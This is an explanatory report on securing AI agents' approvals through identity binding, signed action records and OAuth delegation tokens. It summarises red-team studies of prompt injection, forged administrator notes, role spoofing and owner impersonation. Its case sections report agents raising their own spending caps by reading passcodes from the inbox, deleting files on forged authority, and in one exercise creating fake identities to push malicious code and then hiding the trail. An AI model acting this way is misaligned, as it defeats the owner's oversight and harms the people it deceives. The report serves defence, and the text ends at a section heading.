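# Binding approvals to actor, target and scope to prevent impersonation of users and administrators

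## What an approval has to prove

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools to send email, pay invoices, edit files or change account settings. It acts in somebody's name and with that person's access. A mistaken or manipulated agent can do real damage with that access, so most products pause before a consequential step and wait for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found such a pause, which it calls runtime approval, in 15 of them. The approval usually comes from a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) notes that some deployed agents already ask a second language model instead.

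Whoever runs the bank or mail server that acts on an approval has to treat it as evidence that the right person agreed to the right action. Anyone who can fake the person's identity or what they agreed to can trigger an action that nobody approved.

### Authentication, authorisation and approval

The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that belongs to a particular account. This is narrower than the everyday sense of establishing who is there, because anyone who holds a security key and can unlock it authenticates as its owner.

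Authorisation concerns what that party may do. NIST describes it as verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity, where "approved" means only that some policy permits it. For example, a company's policy might let payments staff, but not interns, pay suppliers. Somebody wrote that rule months ago without any particular payment in mind.

From here on, "approval" means a decision about a particular action. A person can log in correctly and hold every right needed to make a payment without having agreed to the payment that goes out. A physical gesture does not by itself show that they agreed. NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a step, such as a button press, that confirms a person means to log in and stops malware from using the login without their knowledge. The press is good evidence that someone wanted to authenticate, but it doesn't show what they wanted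 done next. Similarly, a one-time passcode sent by text message or email proves access to a phone or mailbox but carries no information about the action it unlocks.

Standards writers have not yet settled how these pieces fit together for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft open for comment until April 2026, put identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings. They ask readers how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a human has to authorise a step, and how to trace an agent's action back to that authorisation.

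### A payment of 480 euros

Dana runs a small firm, and her agent handles its invoices. One afternoon the agent asks to pay 480 euros to Alder, a supplier.

Dana is the principal, the person on whose authority the agent acts. She is also the approver, who accepts or rejects the request, though in a larger firm a finance manager might do that. The actor is whoever carries out the action. Here that is one session of Dana's agent, rather than the agent as a whole, because the agent may be running several jobs at once and only one of them is handling Alder's invoice.

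The target is what the action affects. A payment goes to an account number, so its target is that account, and "Alder" is only a label. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). That check compares the account with the name on the payment order, not with what the agent told Dana.

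The scope is the set of limits on what Dana approves, here one payment of 480 euros today. Her approval does not cover two payments, a payment of 4,800 euros, or the same sum again next month. To approve several future payments at once, she can give a standing grant, but then she must also approve the number of payments, the ceiling and the expiry date.

Now suppose the agent is dishonest. It sends Dana exactly the same message, 480 euros to Alder for the invoice, but the instruction it has prepared for the bank contains a different account number. Dana says yes. Authentication succeeds because the reply really is from Dana. Authorisation also succeeds because the agent may pay suppliers and the sum is ordinary. The failure is in the approval, because Dana agreed to the payment described in the message and the bank made a different one.

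### Three directions of impersonation

An attacker can pose to the agent as Dana or as the firm's administrator. The agent reads messages from many places and has to treat some of them as orders. If it identifies senders by a display name or a confident tone, anyone who copies those gains Dana's authority over it. Something other than the agent therefore has to verify the sender's identity. An attacker can also gain authority through prompt injection, where the model takes text inside material it reads, such as an invoice or a web page, for an instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that automated defences cannot reliably tell hostile instructions from legitimate ones when an agent has many tools and an open-ended task. If they are right, the solution has to include a check that does not depend on the model's judgement.

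The agent can pose as Dana to the bank, even without an attack, if somebody has set it up to log in as her. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one access credential for another, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within some limits, and a service that accepts the credential cannot tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and the service can tell that A is acting for B, typically because the credential names both. The standard leaves the choice to local policy.

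If an agent acts under Dana's name, her bank cannot require that a request and its confirmation come from different parties, because it sees both as coming from Dana. The worst case is when the agent can do this in the approval system itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes an agent that finds its human overseer's credentials through poorly secured tool connections and then acts as the overseer, bypassing human oversight completely. The paper derives this attack from a model of the system and does not report a test of it. The remedy is to keep the approver's credentials where none of the agent's tools can reach them and to give the agent its own.

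Finally, a false request can look genuine to the approver, as Dana's dishonest payment did. Nobody used a false identity in that case, so stronger logins would not have helped. Dana lacked a trusted display, which is a screen that the agent can neither write to nor cover. It would have shown details taken directly from the bank instruction. A language model approving payments in Dana's place would need such a display too. Wang and colleagues point out that injected text that misleads an agent may also mislead the model judging it.

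One fraud can combine all three directions. Suppose an email that appears to come from Dana gives the agent new bank details for Alder. The agent believes it, sends the real Dana an approval request that mentions only Alder's name, and submits the payment under Dana's login, as the firm had set it up to do. The firm loses the 480 euros even though nobody stole Dana's password.

### Digests, signatures, nonces and passkeys

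The repairs rest on a few cryptographic parts, all of them older than AI agents.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data of any length. NIST requires that it be infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest under an approved hash function, so changing one digit of an account number changes the digest.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. A shared-key authentication code also reveals tampering, but both sides hold the same key, so either could have computed the code and it cannot show an outsider which of them did.

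A nonce is a value that never repeats under the same key. If every approval includes a new nonce, a gateway can detect and reject a copy of an earlier approval.

A passkey is a private key on the user's device that signs a challenge from one particular website or service. Registering a passkey, called enrolment, needs its own protection because anyone who enrols a key in Dana's name can give approvals as Dana.

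A program writes an action record, which is a complete and standardised description of the payment to Alder, and computes the record's digest. Dana's phone signs a challenge that contains the digest and a nonce. If the agent later tries to use that signature for a payment to another account, the digests differ and the attempt fails.

This arithmetic doesn't help if Dana signs the wrong record. Kodathala and colleagues stress that a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user has only the web page to go by. If the agent had written the text on that page, Dana would have signed the digest of the dishonest payment while reading about the honest one, and the signature would still have verified.

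### The two-part criterion

European payment law dealt with much of this problem before agents came along. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The payer must learn the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. Payment providers must also protect the integrity of the information the payer sees, the requirement that would have mattered to Dana. Two neighbouring articles require that providers accept each code only once and that a breach of one login element, such as the password, not compromise the reliability of the others. The European Parliament is due to vote on a package replacing the parent directive on 14 December 2026, but The Paypers expects most of its provisions to apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

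Most of what can go wrong with a payment involves the amount or the payee. An email has recipients, blind copies, a body and attachments, and if a code were tied only to one recipient, an attacker could still change the rest. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the idea to every detail of an action. By their criterion, an approval protects an agent's action only if compromising the agent is not enough to produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that executes. This report calls these requirements independence and binding.

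Several familiar kinds of approval lack either independence or binding. When Dana types "yes" in the agent's own chat, her approval isn't independent, because the agent wrote the question and anyone who can write in that chat can answer it. A one-time passcode reaches her by a separate route but lacks binding, because it would authorize any payment, not just the one she had in mind. A yes that covers a whole session or a whole tool also lacks binding.

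The study's formal definitions rule out a card on Dana's phone with text written by the agent, though the card could seem to meet the criterion on a quick reading because its signature may well cover the right digest. The definitions list powers that an agent must not have over an approval, such as reading, forging, answering or replaying it. They also forbid the agent to influence what the approver sees, except through the details of the action itself or inside a region labelled as untrusted. This restriction seems right, because an agent that chooses the words Dana reads does not need to forge her answer.

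The study also states the standard as a probability. If the user is honest, the chance that an action executes without the user's approval must be negligible against any attacker with realistic computing power, even one who controls everything the agent can reach: its memory, its tools, the chat, the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. The user must have approved exactly that action, with one exception: a standing grant also counts if the action satisfies the limits the user signed.

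Independence in this sense depends on where the key is stored and hardly at all on its type. A passkey on the machine that runs the agent counts as something Dana possesses for two-factor login, but it gives her no independence from the agent. The same passkey on her phone does. Even then, the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the phone and that no action can reach the bank without going through the check. It also doesn't protect an approver who reads a truthful request and wrongly agrees to it, as Dana might if she saw the full new account number and thought it was Alder's.

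To test the criterion, Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a gateway outside the agent's reach that checks requested actions and carries out those it allows. When an action needs approval, ASU turns the request into an action record, shows the approver a card made from it, has a passkey on the user's phone sign the digest, and executes only the record it stored. The tests simulated human approvers with assumed error rates and used 15 current language models as automated approvers. The results therefore apply to the design and those models, and don't show how often people would notice a fraud.

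## How users and administrators are impersonated

Every case here comes from researchers' tests, so they show what can go wrong but not how often criminals succeed. Most involved test accounts or simulated services, but ServiceNow's flaw was in software that companies were using, and one British test reached strangers who did not know about it. The first cases involve outsiders who pose as an agent's user or administrator, and the later ones involve agents that pass for the user.

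### A copied name

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Each had an owner, an email account, lasting memory and its own machine, and talked to people mainly through the chat service Discord. With most safeguards off, the agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files, and no rule restricted their use of tools.

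A researcher named Chris owned an agent named Ash. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, but Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed the impersonation because a Discord account keeps the same ID when its display name changes.

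The same change of name worked in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the name and the tone of the messages as sufficient proof of identity. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and notes on the people it dealt with. The impostor also gave Ash a new name and reassigned administrative access to it.

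A record of who held which ID protected Ash in the old channel, but Ash had no such record in the new one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions so it is available everywhere. They add that this would work only within Discord, since an agent that also reads email and other services may find no stable ID to compare. This approach would also leave the comparison to the model. Software that checks the ID before a message reaches the agent would be safer, because nothing a sender writes can make it skip the check.

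Several researchers failed to pose as an owner before one found the private-channel route, so withstanding a few attempts is weak evidence that an agent can resist impersonation. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the route again to have Ash circulate an invented accusation against a named person. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking what was going on. Ash was allowed to send email, and nothing required the real Chris to approve a message to all its contacts.

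Asking for confirmation does not help if the question goes to the account whose owner is in doubt. In another test, a researcher wrote to two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own email address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. They then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was really Andy. The reply was "I am still me, your creator", and they treated the question as settled.

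A thief who controlled Andy's account would have given the same answer. The agents, Doug and Mira, also compared their conclusions and treated their agreement as further evidence, although both were relying on the account under suspicion. To settle the question, they needed a way to verify Andy's identity that someone in control of the account would not also have, such as a key he had enrolled earlier on another device. Andy would need this too if he were ever locked out, since the agents dismissed every other form of proof the sender offered.

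Ash made a different mistake with a researcher who was not its owner. She emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it found that it could reset its entire local email setup. It warned her that this was a drastic option and asked her twice to confirm, which she did both times. Ash then wiped the setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand, but the email was still on the provider's server.

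Both confirmations came from someone with no authority over the mailbox, so they did not protect it. When an agent pauses for approval before a destructive step, it has to identify the approver from a record of who owns the target, because the person in the conversation may be the one the pause is meant to guard against.

### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for help desks and internal requests. Its chatbot accepts messages from outside services such as Slack, so employees can order equipment or file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that anyone who knew an employee's email address could use the chatbot as that employee.

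Two checks should have prevented this. An outside service had to present a secret to show that it was a permitted integration, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. ServiceNow then had to match the person writing with an account. For the integrations introduced with its AI agents, it required only an existing email address. It did not check the employee's password, second login factor or company sign-on.

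AppOmni considered these faults fairly minor by themselves. An impostor could write to support staff as a colleague, which might help with a fraud, but could not read the replies. The flaw became serious because an outsider could use the same route to start the agents. One example agent, which ServiceNow installed for every customer of the product, could create records of any kind. In AppOmni's demonstration, the agent used an administrator's rights to create a new account and give it administrator rights.

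Once ServiceNow had linked the outsider to the administrator's account, all later steps were within that administrator's rights, so authorisation checks did not block them.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report, and removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company had updated most of the installations it hosts, had sent patches to partners and to customers who host their own, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni recommends requiring a second login factor to link an outside identity to an account, setting up an approval process for agents, and retiring unused agents.

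Linking an account is like enrolment and needs at least as much proof as a login. The demonstration would also have failed, even with the false link in place, if the new administrator account had needed separate approval on a device the real administrator had enrolled.

### Forged authority in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks and read them later. An attacker who can add to those notes can write one and attribute it to an administrator. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how often models act on such notes.

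The agents in the test had a tool for deleting files. Their memory contained a genuine note to preserve a directory and a forged note, under an official-looking heading, to delete it. The developer instructed the agents to consult their memory but left out one ordinary safeguard, a prohibition on deletion. The deletion commands went to a simulated system, so no real files were at risk.

Between June and August 2026, Leong tested one wording of the forged note on 46 endpoints (online services through which programs reach a model) from six vendors, and got results for 45, with at least 150 trials per condition. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered the directory's deletion in every trial. Without the claim of authority, GPT-4.1-mini never ordered it, GPT-5.1 did so in 36% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 62%.

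In more than 2,400 trials with explicit claims of authority, no Anthropic endpoint complied, and newer releases from other vendors tended to resist better than older ones. That resistance depended partly on wording. GPT-5.5 withstood the standard note but deleted in 80% to 100% of trials with some reworded versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted in 69.3% of trials when Leong built the message differently.

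Leong tried 50 versions of the note on 29 endpoints to see how much the wording matters. The average failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Before collecting the data, Leong had decided to count only commands that named the protected directory, which gives 1.21%. Many models instead deleted the folder above it, which on a real machine would normally delete the protected directory too. Counting those as well gives 12.9%, and counting every deletion anywhere gives 20.2%. Leong chose the second definition only after seeing the results, which is a reason for caution, but it comes closest to what the owner of the files would care about. By that definition, 13 of the 29 endpoints failed in more than 5% of trials and eight never failed.

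These figures come from Leong's October 2026 correction. The August version gave only the 1.21% rate and relied on a keyword count that seemed to show GPT-4.1-mini recognising the forgery and obeying it anyway. Most of those keywords were in sentences saying, for example, that there was no sign of fabrication. When two other models read the replies from a repeat of that test, at most one reply in 150 treated the claim as fabricated, so GPT-4.1-mini had mostly believed the note.

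It is unclear how much the official tone contributes. Leong also tried a casual request from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no rank. All ten endpoints in that comparison carried out the request, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials, and six did so more often than they obeyed the forged administrator. Teaching models to be suspicious of grand titles would do little to stop such casual requests, because the underlying problem is that models act on notes nobody has verified.

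A false claim of authority has more effect when the agent has been forbidden to do what the user asks. In a further test, the developer's instructions allowed the agent only to read files, and the user asked for a deletion. Leong added a note saying that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised. With this note, GPT-4.1-mini carried out the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none. When a note of the same length gave only a practical reason for the deletion, none of the three models carried it out.

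Instructions to the model help, but their effect varies with the model and the wording. With an explicit ban on deletion and a new set of forged notes, 15 models still deleted in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 failures. Because the ban and the notes were both new, the low rate can't be attributed to the ban alone. Leong also asked models to inspect their notes for forged claims before acting. GPT-4.1-mini deleted in only six of 150 trials with one version of that request, but in all 150 with another that ended by telling it to go ahead with the user's request.

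Leong therefore put the check in a gateway outside the model. The gateway admits only signed notes to the agent's memory and compares every deletion with the scope in a signed token. In 1,350 trials, it rejected all 750 notes that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. Agents tried 83 times to delete files outside a token's scope, and every attempt failed. The checks always give the same answer to the same input, so these results confirm that the program works as its author intended, but they don't measure how well it would withstand someone looking for a flaw in it.

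The gateway did not protect files within the permitted scope. In 31 of 42 trials, a party with a valid token got the model to delete files that the token covered. Authentication and authorisation both succeeded, but nobody had to approve the deletion of those particular files.

### Text that passes for the user

A chat model reads the developer's instructions, the user's messages and whatever its tools return as one stream. The surrounding software inserts special markers to show who supplied each part. A web page cannot contain a real marker, so in principle the model can always tell the user's words from a tool's output.

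*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models often fail to distinguish the user's messages from imitations. The researchers planted text in tool results and gave it the layout and style of a new user message. Some models would refuse certain tasks no matter who asked, so the researchers compared how often each model carried out the planted request with how often it carried out a task for the real user. A ratio near 100% means that the model gave the impostor about as much authority as the user. The table gives rounded results for office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for injected instructions, with the most resistant models first.

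| Model | Real user asks | Planted text asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the office tasks, but both still obeyed the planted text about two-thirds as often as they obeyed the user. The researchers then built a simpler test with harmless errands involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating. The planted request succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had shown almost no resistance on the office tasks, so no model was resistant in both settings.

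The planted text in these tests reached the model unaltered, which helped the attacker. A tool that removes or rewrites anything resembling a marker would make the imitation harder. Crude imitations can fail even without such filtering. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent dismissed more than a dozen messages with invented administrator tags.

Edelman and colleagues found that models are deceived because they infer the speaker partly from style and partly from anything that looks like a marker. These shortcuts nearly always give the right answer in training, so training does little to teach the strict rule. The mixture varies by model; Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by style alone but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by style. The researchers also retrained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of deception at a time. It learned to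 resist new examples of that kind but gained little or no resistance to the other, which suggests that vendors who patch attacks as they appear will leave gaps.

The researchers' proposed defence relies on the software running the model, which has a record of where each piece of text came from. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect whether the model is treating a passage as tool output. If a passage came from a tool but the probe indicates that the model isn't treating it as tool output, the software raises an alarm. The probe separated clean conversations from successful attacks almost perfectly, and did better than detectors trained on examples of attacks. Oddly, it worked best when trained on conversations of random tokens.

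Asking the model who wrote a passage was much less reliable, because the planted text could include an instruction about how to answer. When it did, Gemma 4 31B missed nearly every attack and Qwen3.5-27B caught only a quarter.

The probe has to run where the model runs, so a company that rents a closed model depends on the vendor to install it. It also misses hostile text that doesn't try to pose as the user. The probe would give Dana's bank a useful filter on what her agent reads, but no evidence that she had agreed to a payment.

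### Agents that answer for their users

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets that a person can hand over to an agent. The owner can cap how much the agent may spend per payment, day, week or month. When somebody tries to change a cap through the wallet's command-line program, Circle emails the owner a one-time passcode and applies the change only after receiving that passcode.

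*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could also read its owner's email, as assistants of this kind often can. The agent had an email tool, a web tool and a Circle wallet holding 10 USDC on a live payment network, with a limit of 0.01 USDC per payment and per day. The agent was told to act only on the user's instructions and to treat the contents of emails as information, never as orders. No task mentioned the limit or how to change it.

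They ran ten models twenty times each under three conditions, 600 runs in all.

| Task | Hostile email in the inbox | Result, in at least one of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | None | 9 of 10 models raised the cap |
| Pay the same invoices | Urges the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 models raised the cap |
| Summarise the inbox | Poses as the user and asks for 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10 models raised the cap and paid |

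The first row involves no attacker. The user asked for all three invoices to be paid on one day, which would have exceeded the cap that the user had set earlier. In at least one run each, nine models resolved the conflict by asking Circle for a higher cap, reading the passcode in the inbox and entering it. The code was correct and came from the right mailbox, so Circle could not detect that the owner had never seen it.

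Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that never tried to get around the cap. It paid what the cap allowed and told the user which invoices were left. The other nine varied a good deal, both between models and between runs, and the more capable ones did not reliably behave better. Occasional lapses are a distinct hazard because an owner who has watched an agent respect the cap for weeks will reasonably conclude that the cap works, and may find out otherwise only after switching to a new model or on the one bad run.

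Adding a hostile email to the invoice task made no clear difference overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when the email was present, because they recognised it as a probable attack and asked the user. When there was no hostile email, they sometimes raised the cap without asking anyone.

The inbox task was closer to ordinary fraud. The attacker sent a series of emails in the user's name that asked for a payment and answered in advance any question the agent might raise. Models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families often paid, and Gemini 2.5 Flash paid in one run. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Breckenridge and colleagues refined a single set of emails to work on as many models as possible, so emails tailored to one model might succeed more often.

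A model that avoids one of these failures may still commit the other. Most of the newer models were good at noticing a stranger who posed as the user, but nearly all of them were willing to impersonate the user at Circle's checkpoint when a task seemed to require it. Better attack detection would not have helped there, because the inbox contained only genuine invoices and a genuine passcode.

The researchers told Circle about their results before publishing them, and Circle responded with a warning in its documentation against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the passcodes. That is good advice, but it leaves the safeguard to users who may have chosen such an agent because it handles both their money and their email. Breckenridge and colleagues also doubt that an owner can reliably shut an agent out of a mailbox, since the agent may find stored passwords or a browser that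 is still logged in.

According to Anthropic, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for credentials and reached resources that the company had deliberately withheld. Ditz and colleagues had reasoned that an agent could, in theory, steal an overseer's credentials, and these episodes suggest that agents do at least search for credentials in practice. A stronger safeguard is to have the owner give approval on a device the agent cannot reach.

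### Access that the task never mentioned

Many online services show a consent screen when an outside application requests access to a user's account. The user is supposed to read the request and press a button to approve it. A browser agent working in the user's logged-in session can press the same button, and the service treats the approval as the user's.

In one scenario in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to summarise a page. Someone with write access to the page had added a two-sentence note that presented an access approval as a step in the work. In another scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's future billing events. The agents granted the access or registered the address in all 73 runs. They did neither in the 92 runs where a harmless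 note was used instead, so they were following the planted text and not acting on their own initiative.

The tests ran on a local server that treated every request as coming from the logged-in user and issued no real access after approval. The server didn't require a new login or passkey at approval, so a service with an extra check at that point might have stopped some of the attempts.

An instruction to the model was a weak substitute. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's own task could authorise a grant of access and that it should not trust text on web pages. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only one in ten succeeded on a version of the pages that labelled the planted note as untrusted and used the usual vocabulary of access requests. Real attackers do not label their notes as untrusted, so a company that tested only the labelled pages would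 greatly overestimate the protection its instruction gives.

The defence that worked had the service compare each request with a list of what the user's task authorised. The service received this list before the agent started, and it specified the application and the account or exact address. The agents were as easy to mislead as before and sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, but the service rejected it every time. The service allowed all 73 requests that the user's task had named.

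When the task named one account and the web page specified another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs. A list that named only the application would have allowed the wrong account. The service also needs to receive the list by a route that web pages cannot influence, which Hossen's test provided as part of its setup.

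In 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to grant access, the agent's closing summary still told the user to approve the access as a next step. The attacker's request thus reached the real approver through the user's own assistant. A user who followed the advice would have granted the access personally, and the approval would have passed any identity check. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision to the user directly.

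### Invented colleagues

Agents sometimes refuse to go along with deception. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' study refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even after a researcher explained that it was only an exercise. But an agent did go along with deception in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents worked on a simulated network but also had open access to the internet. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use against cyber misuse, and its instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

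In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where maintainers review and approve proposed changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent could create accounts that looked like a group of people who agreed with it, so it did not need to steal anyone's account. Nothing about the accounts showed that one actor controlled them all. New accounts, however many appeared, would not influence a project that gives weight only to reviewers whose keys it enrolled beforehand. An agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so several actors shared one account name. After somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity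 to make it look harmless.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs that were solvable as intended. The institute's general security monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards. AISI is now restricting internet access in these exercises and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. The public versions of these models have the filters that the tested versions lacked, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It also acknowledges that several of the attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people stopped them, with no dependable technical barrier as a backup.

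## Giving the person, the agent and the approver separate identities

If Dana's agent logs in with her password and pays the wrong supplier, the bank's log records the payment as hers. She has no way to prove that the agent made it, and the bank cannot set a lower payment limit for the agent without also lowering hers.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on its website, describes lending personal and work accounts to agents as already common, and argues against it. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It also objects to running an agent under an employee's account on the employee's own computer, since the agent can then pass for the employee and reach everything the employee can. It points mostly to existing standards to fix these problems, such as OAuth, which gives one program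 limited access to a person's account at another service.

Separate identities are harder to enforce for consumers' agents. A company can issue identities to its own agents, but an online shop has little control over the agents its customers bring. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the shop may not be able to tell which of them is logged in. NIST expects people to keep sharing logins until the secure way is also easy.

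The post is advice, and formal guidance is some way off. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites views on what the project should cover.

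### A token that names both parties

Under OAuth, a program presents a token, usually a short piece of signed data, instead of a password. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one that identifies both the person and the agent.

In Dana's case the session that handles Alder's invoice starts with two tokens. One represents Dana and comes from her own login at the bank. The other represents the session. The session sends both to the bank's login server and names the service it wants to use. The server checks them, applies the bank's rules and issues a third token. Decoded, it could look like this (the values are invented, but the layout follows the standard's own example of delegation):

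```json
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "customer-20417",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1796394600,
  "act": {
    "iss": "firm-agents",
    "sub": "invoice-agent/session-8831"
  }
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. `sub`, the subject, is Dana's customer number. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which falls on the afternoon of 4 December 2026. `act` names the actor, the session using Dana's authority.

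If the session had sent only Dana's token, the server could have issued an otherwise identical token without the `act` field, which would have identified only Dana to the payment service. The standard permits this, and it also lets a server omit the actor even when the session has identified itself. A bank that wants to tell agents from customers therefore has to configure its login server to require an actor token from every program registered as an agent, and to name the actor in the tokens it issues.

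The login server should also authenticate the program that asks for an exchange, because otherwise anyone who finds a copy of Dana's token can exchange it for others. It can read the token's `may_act` field, which names the party allowed to act for Dana, and refuse an exchange requested by any other agent.

The `scope` field is much coarser than the scope of an approval. It lists permissions, here the permission to create payments, and includes nothing about 480 euros or Alder. The token proves that Dana's agent may request payments on her behalf, but the bank still needs evidence that she approved this payment.

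### Handing the job to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice session passes the payment to a second agent that does nothing but prepare bank transfers. The first session could simply hand over its token, but then the bank would go on attributing every request to the invoice session. Instead, the sub-agent takes the token it received to the login server, adds one that represents itself, and asks for an exchange of its own. Dana remains the subject of the new token, and the `act` field now has two layers:

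```json
"act": {
  "iss": "firm-agents",
  "sub": "transfer-agent/session-112",
  "act": {
    "iss": "firm-agents",
    "sub": "invoice-agent/session-8831"
  }
}
```

The outer layer identifies the current actor, and the inner layer identifies the agent that had the job before. An investigator can follow the chain back to Dana however long it grows.

Jones and colleagues require the bank to decide whether to allow a request using only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed only for information. If the firm distrusts an agent and wants to keep anything that passed through it from reaching the bank, the login server has to enforce that when it issues the token.

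The standard also does not require the sub-agent's token to permit less than the one it replaces. An exchange leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between the two, so cancelling the invoice session's token may not cancel the sub-agent's. If Dana stopped her invoice agent mid-job, a transfer agent could still be acting in her name. Short expiry times limit the damage, and a login server that records which token came from which can cancel them all together.

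According to McGuinness (2026), in the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, existing specifications provide the parts for describing this chain but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. Until the industry agrees on one, a bank can't count on a standard field to show whether `act` refers to a person or to software.

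### Identifiers that do not change hands

The subject of Dana's token is a customer number, which identifies her more reliably than her name or email address would. Anyone can copy a display name, as the researcher who took over Ash did. An email address is harder to copy, but many people know it, and the company may reassign it when an employee leaves. An agent that recognises its administrator by email address would then obey the address's new holder.

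A stable identifier is one that the issuer never reassigns and the account's owner can't edit. Two companies can both have a customer 20417, so a service has to compare the issuer as well as the identifier. Jones and colleagues write that identifying an actor may likewise require both issuer and subject, and they mention an email address only as useful extra information. An agent's identifier should also specify the session, as it does in Dana's token.

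Targets also need identifiers separate from their names. Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference code of the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google scheme for purchases by agents, and found that it matches permitted payees by merchant identifier, so a lookalike name can't redirect a payment. However, the sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, so two different payees can look identical to the approver. The software should compare identifiers and show the name beside them, since few people could recognise Alder by its account number.

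### Tokens tied to a key

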